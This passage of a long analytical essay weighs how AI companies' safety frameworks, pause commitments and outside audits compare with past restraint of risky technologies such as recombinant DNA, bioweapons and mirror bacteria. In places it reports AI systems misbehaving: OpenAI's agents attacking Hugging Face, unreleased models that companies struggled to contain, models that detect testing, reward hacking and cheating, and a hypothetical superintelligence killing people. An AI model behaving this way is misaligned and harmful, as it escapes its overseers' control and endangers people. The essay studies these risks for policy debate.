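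The stage-gate also had no authority over anyone who did not need the councils' money. In 2022, the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. In response, the Mexican government announced a ban on such experiments. SPICE shows that a public funder can halt a small project when the researchers are willing to listen, but it is weak evidence that the same approach could stop a project that is both dangerous and profitable.

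### How AI companies' safety frameworks work

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble stage-gates, except that the company writes the criteria and judges the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' frameworks, all of which set capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold in testing, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company adds the safeguards it has decided are necessary at that level.

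For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for biological weapons. For models that pass the lower one, Anthropic promises filters at least as strong as those it already uses, controls on which customers can bypass the filters, payments to people who find ways around them, and security against model theft. It applies these protections to its current models.

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to define. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold does not apply if AI is greatly speeding up research but other things are slowing it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. It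 reasoned that a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The argument is fair, but the change also shows that a company can redefine a threshold while its models are getting closer to it.

### What happened to the commitments to pause

A stage-gate has little force if a project can fail it and still go ahead. Anthropic appeared to accept this in its first policy, published in September 2023. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels implicitly required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

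Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the commitment had never been unconditional. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was binding.

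The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model is now mainly a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that meet the threshold for automated research:

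- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

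Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but that wording leaves the decision to its managers.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged its reputation, and keeping one would have been a credible warning to governments. Under the new policy, Anthropic could say in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

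However, the two came to see the revision more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on the models it sells and its most significant internal ones. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

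Other developers had allowed themselves similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would not deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. But Fortune (2025) reported that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder adds that OpenAI would do this only if the overall level of risk did not increase. That condition is hard to apply, because the company would have to estimate how much harm its own model added to a danger that another developer had already created.

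Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the new version an improvement, partly because it strengthens security. But it calls the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

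A few months later, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company halted some of its research. On 7 August, it decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on the latest models intended for release for two weeks. In mid-August, it was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones.

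This is better evidence that an AI company will accept some delay than any written promise. OpenAI reports that the changes were very expensive and slowed its research. It also introduced a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue: staff should pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

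But the pause was short, and OpenAI alone decided when to start and end it. It also came after an accident, so it does not show that the framework would have stopped a model whose first serious failure was fatal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. By November, OpenAI had introduced a newer version.

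The July accident also happened during testing, before release. A review held only when a model is about to go on sale comes too late to prevent this kind of failure, just as the SPICE review came too late to question the project itself. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development.

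### Who should have to prove what?

Andrea Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, argued that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong people. A company could keep building larger models until tests showed that they were dangerous. In other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, a company has to show that a plan is safe before it can proceed. Miotti first posted this critique in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its policy, and developed it in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025).

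He also objects that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for all of them, and that users often discover new abilities long after a model's release. He argues that developers did not know how to control the most advanced systems they expected to build, so they might detect a danger and be unable to fix it. His objection to enforcement is that each company decided how much risk to accept and when a competitor's behaviour excused it from its own rules.

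When evidence is poor, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose tests cannot settle whether a model would resist human control. The company continues if critics must demonstrate the danger, but stops if it must demonstrate safety itself. METR described almost exactly this situation in its October review, where it agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's case inadequate for ruling out misalignment. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers may publish such a judgement but cannot halt a project.

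Anthropic has partly answered Miotti's objection. Since October 2024, it has required an argument that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, and it now recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Its policy also calls for third parties to decide which companies must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. The company and its critic are closer in principle than they were in 2023, but they still disagree about what a company should do before governments create such a system. Miotti wants governments to restrict the largest training runs by law, while Anthropic believes it should usually continue developing its models.

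Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, so a burden of proof strict enough to require certainty would amount to a ban. Regulators could instead ask for evidence that the risk is below a stated level, as nuclear regulators do. But reactor engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have nothing comparable for models that may detect when someone is testing them.

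### The companies' defence

Anthropic's main defence is that stopping while others continue could make the world less safe. It argues in its policy that if only careful developers pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not happened by July 2026 but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

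Researchers at OpenAI had described the underlying problem seven years earlier. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) defined responsible development to include being willing to abandon projects that fail a high standard of safety. They pointed out that a company can lose its lead by doing this, and that customers, courts and regulators may do too little to reward care in AI. Companies may therefore hurry even if they would all prefer to be careful.

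A simple example shows when this happens. Two companies are developing the same kind of AI, and each can be careful or hurry. If only one hurries, it leads the market and gains 10, while the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, they share the market and gain 5 each. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one hurries and 20% if both do. A company's expected result is its commercial gain minus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe.

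| One company's choice | Cost of catastrophe | Result if its rival is careful | Result if its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 4.6 | −2 |
| Hurry | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Careful | 100 | 3 | −10 |
| Hurry | 100 | 0 | −15 |

If each company would lose 20 in a catastrophe, each does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, a company expects 10 − (0.10 × 20) = 8 if it hurries and 4.6 if it is careful. Against a rival that hurries, it expects 1 if it hurries and −2 if it is careful. Both companies therefore hurry and end up with 1 each, instead of the 4.6 each they would have had if both had been careful. Before any loss from a catastrophe, they share a total of 10 either way, so hurrying only raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 20%.

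If each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. The switch from hurrying to being careful happens between 50 and 62.5. In that range, a company does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one is likely to hurry while the other is careful.

A company's managers could still hurry, even though extinction would kill them too and one might therefore expect them to count it as a loss of far more than 100. They may think the risk is much lower than it is. A manager who puts the loss at 100 but believes that every probability is less than half its true value will act as if the loss were below 50. Managers may also consider only their own company's losses. In a bad but survivable disaster, most of the damage would fall on people whose losses do not appear in either company's accounts.

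A third possibility, the closest to Anthropic's argument, is that the careful company in the example believes joining the race would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, rather than raise it to 20%. It might believe this because its safeguards are better and it could influence the rest of the industry. It should then join however much it fears a catastrophe. Much of the defence depends on this estimate, and every developer has a commercial reason to believe that its own participation makes AI safer. Anthropic may be right about itself, but several companies could claim to be the most careful, and they could not all be right.

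Rules can change the result without changing anyone's beliefs. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 20, a penalty of 4 for hurrying would reduce its payoff from 8 to 4 against a careful rival and from 1 to −3 against a hurried one. Being careful would then give the higher payoff in both cases. But a regulator would have to detect hurrying reliably. If it caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would need to be about 8.

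### How rivals might cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation easier: high trust, large gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates while its rival does not, small gains for a company that does not cooperate while its rival does, and large losses for everyone if nobody cooperates. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 20 to 100 in the example strengthens the last of these. At a loss of 20, trust would make no difference, because a company does better by hurrying even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. But if leading were worth only 6, perhaps because buyers disliked rushed products, a company would do better by being careful against a careful rival (4.6 compared with 4) and by hurrying against one that hurried (1 compared with −2). Its decision would then depend on whether it trusted its rival to be careful.

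They also stress that being first may not be so valuable. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better. An AI race also may not have a finishing line. If the two companies in the original example faced the same choice repeatedly, each could promise to be careful as long as the other was. A company that broke the agreement would gain 3.4 once and lose 3.6 in every later round, so a company that gave reasonable weight to future rounds would stay careful. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither expects one victory to settle the race for good, as a company might if it believes superintelligence is close.

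*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines a race with one winner. Each team has some level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its precautions determine whether the result is a disaster. The danger tends to increase with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It is lower when skill matters more than risk-taking, because a highly skilled team can be careful and still win.

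They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may cut its precautions to catch up, while one that does not know its position has less reason to take that risk. This complicates the case for transparency, because publishing evidence about safeguards can build the trust that Askell and colleagues want, but evidence about capabilities may intensify a race.

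In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the site ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' scores on a measure of text prediction had changed over time, to help the industry agree on when a model reaches a threshold. Altman and Brockman do not yet say where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. But they do state that OpenAI, like Anthropic, thinks a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

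### Speed and secrecy

AI also differs from SPICE in ways other than competition. OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool, drafted *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a document from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. The title page carries a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, so the document is a poor source for individual facts, but readers can judge its argument on the merits.

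The ASU analysis starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems increasingly improve themselves while companies and governments compete for the lead. Capabilities jump every month, laboratories keep their discoveries secret, and governments measure success by national power, which leaves little room for public discussion. The analysis concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone", though not obsolete, and would need international enforcement.

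Much of this follows from the scenario's assumptions, which are not presented as inevitable. Real-world evidence is less dramatic. Developers ignored the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In early 2025, a new American administration revoked an order that had required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. These cases show that governments and companies can ignore or abandon precautions, but they do not show that AI was moving too fast for precautions to work.

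The events of August 2026 are better evidence about whether responsible innovation can work fast enough. The review panel for SPICE, a geoengineering project, met in June 2011, and the team cancelled the trial eleven months later. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that its Astra model had crossed the company's most serious hacking threshold. A public consultation on whether to train the model could hardly have begun in that time.

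Speed and secrecy weaken some of the four dimensions more than others. Capability thresholds are a form of anticipation, and AI companies probably put more effort into forecasting extreme harm than SPICE's funders did. Risk reports encourage some reflexivity, since Anthropic has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Inclusion is much weaker because the companies' frameworks have nothing like SPICE's requirement to find out what the public thinks.

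Setting rules in advance could solve part of this problem, because people would not need to hold a new consultation for every model. They could spend a year deciding which capabilities should require a halt, who should judge the evidence, and what would justify starting again. A panel could then apply those rules in days. SPICE's five criteria also existed before its panel met. But the companies would have to let outsiders see unreleased models and accept an unfavourable decision, and competition makes both difficult.

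### Dissent and outside auditors in late 2026

Employees can see evidence that companies keep from the public, and in late 2026 some became openly alarmed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. She reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

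Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The summer's accidents support the first point. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the companies' workforces, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but the sources are unusually well placed to know what the unreleased models can do.

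A few people had already resigned. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

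On 8 October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations can warn the public and make it harder for a company to recruit. But they remove people who might have objected internally to a dangerous project, and the company can replace them with people who worry less. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. In July, however, it restricted its complete risk reports, previously open to all staff with ordinary clearance, to a group of at least 200. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely, but the restriction means fewer employees can check its reasoning.

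The American government has started to involve outside auditors. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by Reuters on 3 December, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

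Auditors could discover that a company had ignored its own thresholds or relied on poor tests, and METR's reviews suggest that competent outsiders do find such weaknesses. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check except each company's own rules. A company that dislikes the auditors' advice can also leave a voluntary agreement. SPICE's panel was also only advisory, but it advised the people who controlled the funding.

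## Has holding back a dangerous technology worked before?

Scientists and governments have held back work on a much larger scale than SPICE's balloon flight. The best-known cases range from a seven-month pause by molecular biologists to a treaty more than fifty years old.

| Case | Who decided | What they held back | How long | Known violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading molecular biologists | Some experiments that combined genes from different species | July 1974 to February 1975, then rules | None |
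| Biological weapons | Governments, by treaty | Developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union, South Africa |
| Gain-of-function research | The US government | Federal money for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | October 2014 to December 2017, with a new pause from May 2025 | None, but people disputed what the pause covered |
| Heritable genome editing | Scientific bodies and national governments | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Since about 2015 | He Jiankui, in 2018 |
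| Mirror bacteria | Scientists and some funders | Creating a mirror organism | Since December 2024 | None |
| AI research on code-breaking | Reportedly the US government | Work that could help to defeat encryption | Some part of 2026 | Unclear |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, although no one had yet been harmed, Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could discuss the danger at a conference. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) concludes that, as far as anyone can know, scientists kept to the moratorium, although Berg had warned that it would delay or even end some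 worthwhile research.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. After three days, the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose containment matched the estimated risk. They continued to defer some experiments, including those that used DNA from dangerous pathogens. American regulators based their rules on these recommendations. The strict early rules slowed some laboratories for a few years, but the first genetically engineered drug, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982.

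It is hard to say whether the moratorium reduced any risk, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg had feared. Regulators began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s. The moratorium was sensible because it gave the scientists time to investigate a possible danger, but they never had to give up anything valuable for good.

Critics suspect that the scientists acted mainly to avoid tougher regulation by outsiders. According to Sundaram, about 150 molecular biologists attended the meeting, along with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means".

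Even if the critics are right about the motive, that motive may help explain why the moratorium held, because any scientist who broke it would have given politicians a reason to step in. The criticism about who attended is harder to answer. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of mostly lay residents studied it. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Non-specialists could evidently handle the subject, so the organisers of Asilomar had little excuse for leaving them out.

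### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined.

The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but its government hardly wanted them. President Nixon's advisers considered them unreliable and thought nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack anyway. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

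The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its scientists also tried to improve these weapons with genetic engineering, a use that the Asilomar conference had left off its agenda. When anthrax leaked from the plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

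The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. Cheating is hard to detect because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention has probably reduced the risk somewhat. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, and an army that must hide them cannot easily train with them. However, the largest biological weapons programme in history grew while the ban was in force. A single release might start a pandemic, so compliance by most members offers little reassurance.

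### Gain-of-function research

After the ferret experiments with bird flu became public, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, from January 2012. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It did so after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

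The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. Some of the exempted teams were trying to infect mice with MERS to test treatments. A broad pause can therefore delay defences against the same diseases that worry its supporters.

Officials also had trouble deciding what the pause covered. In 2016, NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that funded research in Wuhan, whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. The group argued that it did not, and NIH agreed. The viruses were too distantly related to the covid-19 virus to have been its source, but critics still think NIH made the wrong decision.

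The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review proposals likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. By early 2019 it had approved new bird flu experiments by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, without at first announcing or explaining the decisions. The pause delayed this research and led to a review process, but the research continued. The pause also had no effect on laboratories that didn't need American public money.

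In 2024, the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended it in China and other "countries of concern". In July, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials then missed the September deadline for the new policy, so researchers who had lost their funding still did not know which experiments the government would allow.

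### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. At an international summit in December 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

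Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies but did not raise a public alarm. The response afterwards was much firmer. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and prominent scientists called for a global moratorium. A 2020 survey by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies using gene-edited embryos, though five of the 75 had possible exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted them.

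Nobody has confirmed another case since. Most families have lost little from this restraint, because couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it said it would not start a pregnancy until research had shown the method was safe.

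This case is a limited guide to existential risk because the stakes were lower. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed three children, and governments had time to tighten their laws afterwards. They would not have had that chance if he had released something that spread.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala and her co-authors called for mirror bacteria not to be created. This is the closest match to the existential risk argument because they made the call before anyone could build one, without waiting for an accident.

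In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders paid for related work. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and that several American funders have ruled out research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, the British body that recommends responsible innovation to its researchers, did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

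There was still no formal moratorium in February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he was disappointed and thought a rule against research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. In November, Glickstein (2026) still described the policy discussions as "emerging" in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

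Scientists disagree more about the steps that come before a living cell. One such step is a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would build mirror proteins. It could make some medicines cheaper to produce, but it would remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror organism. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if scientists never put it in a cell. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line.

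Ireland (2026) reported in July, in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. This is encouraging, but holding back is easy while nobody is able to make one. The UN's scientific advisers concluded in March that this ability was growing, and that further progress could make the work cheaper and open it to more people.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments to prepare for stronger government action. United Nations University reports that UN advisers want a dedicated global forum to agree on red lines. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but many of them changed their minds after she and her colleagues took them through scenarios of how things could go wrong.

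### The dispute over cryptography

In 2026, the American government reportedly tried to hold back a line of AI research. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed.

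On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

In their own statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a request or announce a pause. They held back publication, but outsiders cannot tell whether they also held back any research.

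Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing cryptographic research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that people trust a code because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

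Her argument is strong for cryptography. A mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and engineers already have replacement standards without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. But theft complicates her argument. If a hostile government would need two years to find an attack itself but could steal one from a company next month, a pause could give defenders most of those two years.

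The argument doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, which will exist only if someone makes them. We have no replacement for the immune system if it fails against them. The argument applies partly to bird flu research, whose supporters say that nature might produce the same virus anyway.

### How much the historical record can prove

Six cases are too few to show how often restraint works, so some researchers have looked for more. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators also blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Grace concludes that a technology's economic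 value does not make it unstoppable. The vaccine example supports this, but it is also a warning about the harm excessive caution can do.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller never got to build a 10-gigaton bomb. A longer list by Maas has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further analysis.

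Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that countries built better than the projects that were abandoned. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers may have stopped because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of the consequences.

These lists may also overstate how often restraint has worked, because a case is only impressive if somebody wanted the technology and could have built it. Few people seriously wanted some of these technologies. A 10-gigaton bomb would have been extremely difficult to deliver, and a general could destroy the same targets with several smaller ones. Other technologies failed for ordinary reasons. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but electric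 cars also had a short range because of the batteries of the time.

Nuclear weapons pass that test. By Maas's count, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal, so roughly 70% of the programmes stopped before producing one. That is a good record for a treaty meant to limit the number of nuclear powers, but it would be terrible if one country with the technology could end civilisation by accident.

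Secret violations distort the record further. The Soviet programme ran for more than fourteen years under the treaty before Pasechnik described it. If outsiders had a 5% chance each year of uncovering such a programme, it would have about a 49% chance of staying hidden for fourteen years (0.95¹⁴). A lack of known violations, as with recombinant DNA, is much better evidence of compliance if somebody was in a position to notice one.

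### When restraint lasted

Restraint lasted longest where people gave up little. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon renounced biological ones, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. People would also give up little by not making mirror bacteria, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them. They would give up more by abandoning virology as a whole, and AI fits the pattern even less well. Maas notes in a Verfassungsblog essay that countries and companies have found it easier to drop a technology when developing it required a long effort with an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies can sell almost every improvement as soon as they make it.

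A ban also works better when everyone can tell what it forbids. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is an unusually clear line, as is creating a living mirror cell, but making a mirror ribosome is not. Officials have struggled for more than a decade to define gain-of-function research. For AI, a ban on training runs above a certain size would be clear enough, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would depend on tests that models may recognise and companies may redefine.

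Someone must also be able to catch and punish violators. China could imprison He because he had announced what he had done, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of finding Biopreparat. Small biology laboratories are still hard to monitor. The largest AI training runs are easier to find because they need data centres, but outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. No public funder can stop the companies' work by withdrawing a grant.

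It also helps to act early. Adamala and her co-authors gave their warning when a mirror organism was still at least a decade away and almost nobody's career or business depended on making one. Holding back will become harder if companies begin to rely on mirror ribosomes. The chance to act early has largely passed for general-purpose AI models, which have more than a billion users and huge investments behind them, but developers could still agree not to build certain kinds of AI system that do not yet exist.

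## Could the development of more powerful AI be halted, and at what cost?

The unbuilt AI system people most often want to ban is superintelligence. Some would go further and halt the training of any model more capable than those already in use. Governments could probably detect the largest training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips. It is much less certain that they would agree to a halt, or keep it in place long enough to justify its costs.

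### The case for a halt

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that "there was no pause". Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, about four months later.

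Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, summarises the reasoning and proposes a treaty.

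An AI model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers that an automated process adjusts, and nobody knows how to set those numbers so that the model has a particular goal. These models are nevertheless getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of doing something else. Developers still cannot prevent reward hacking or stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules. MIRI's researchers consider these problems far easier than controlling a superintelligence, and they expect no second chance if the first attempt to control one fails.

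The accidents of 2026 support the claim that developers have poor control over what they train, but they are weaker evidence that extinction would follow almost inevitably. Models differed widely in Gray Swan's cheating tests, which suggests that developers have some influence over how their models behave. The main dispute is whether developers would keep that influence over a system much cleverer than they are.

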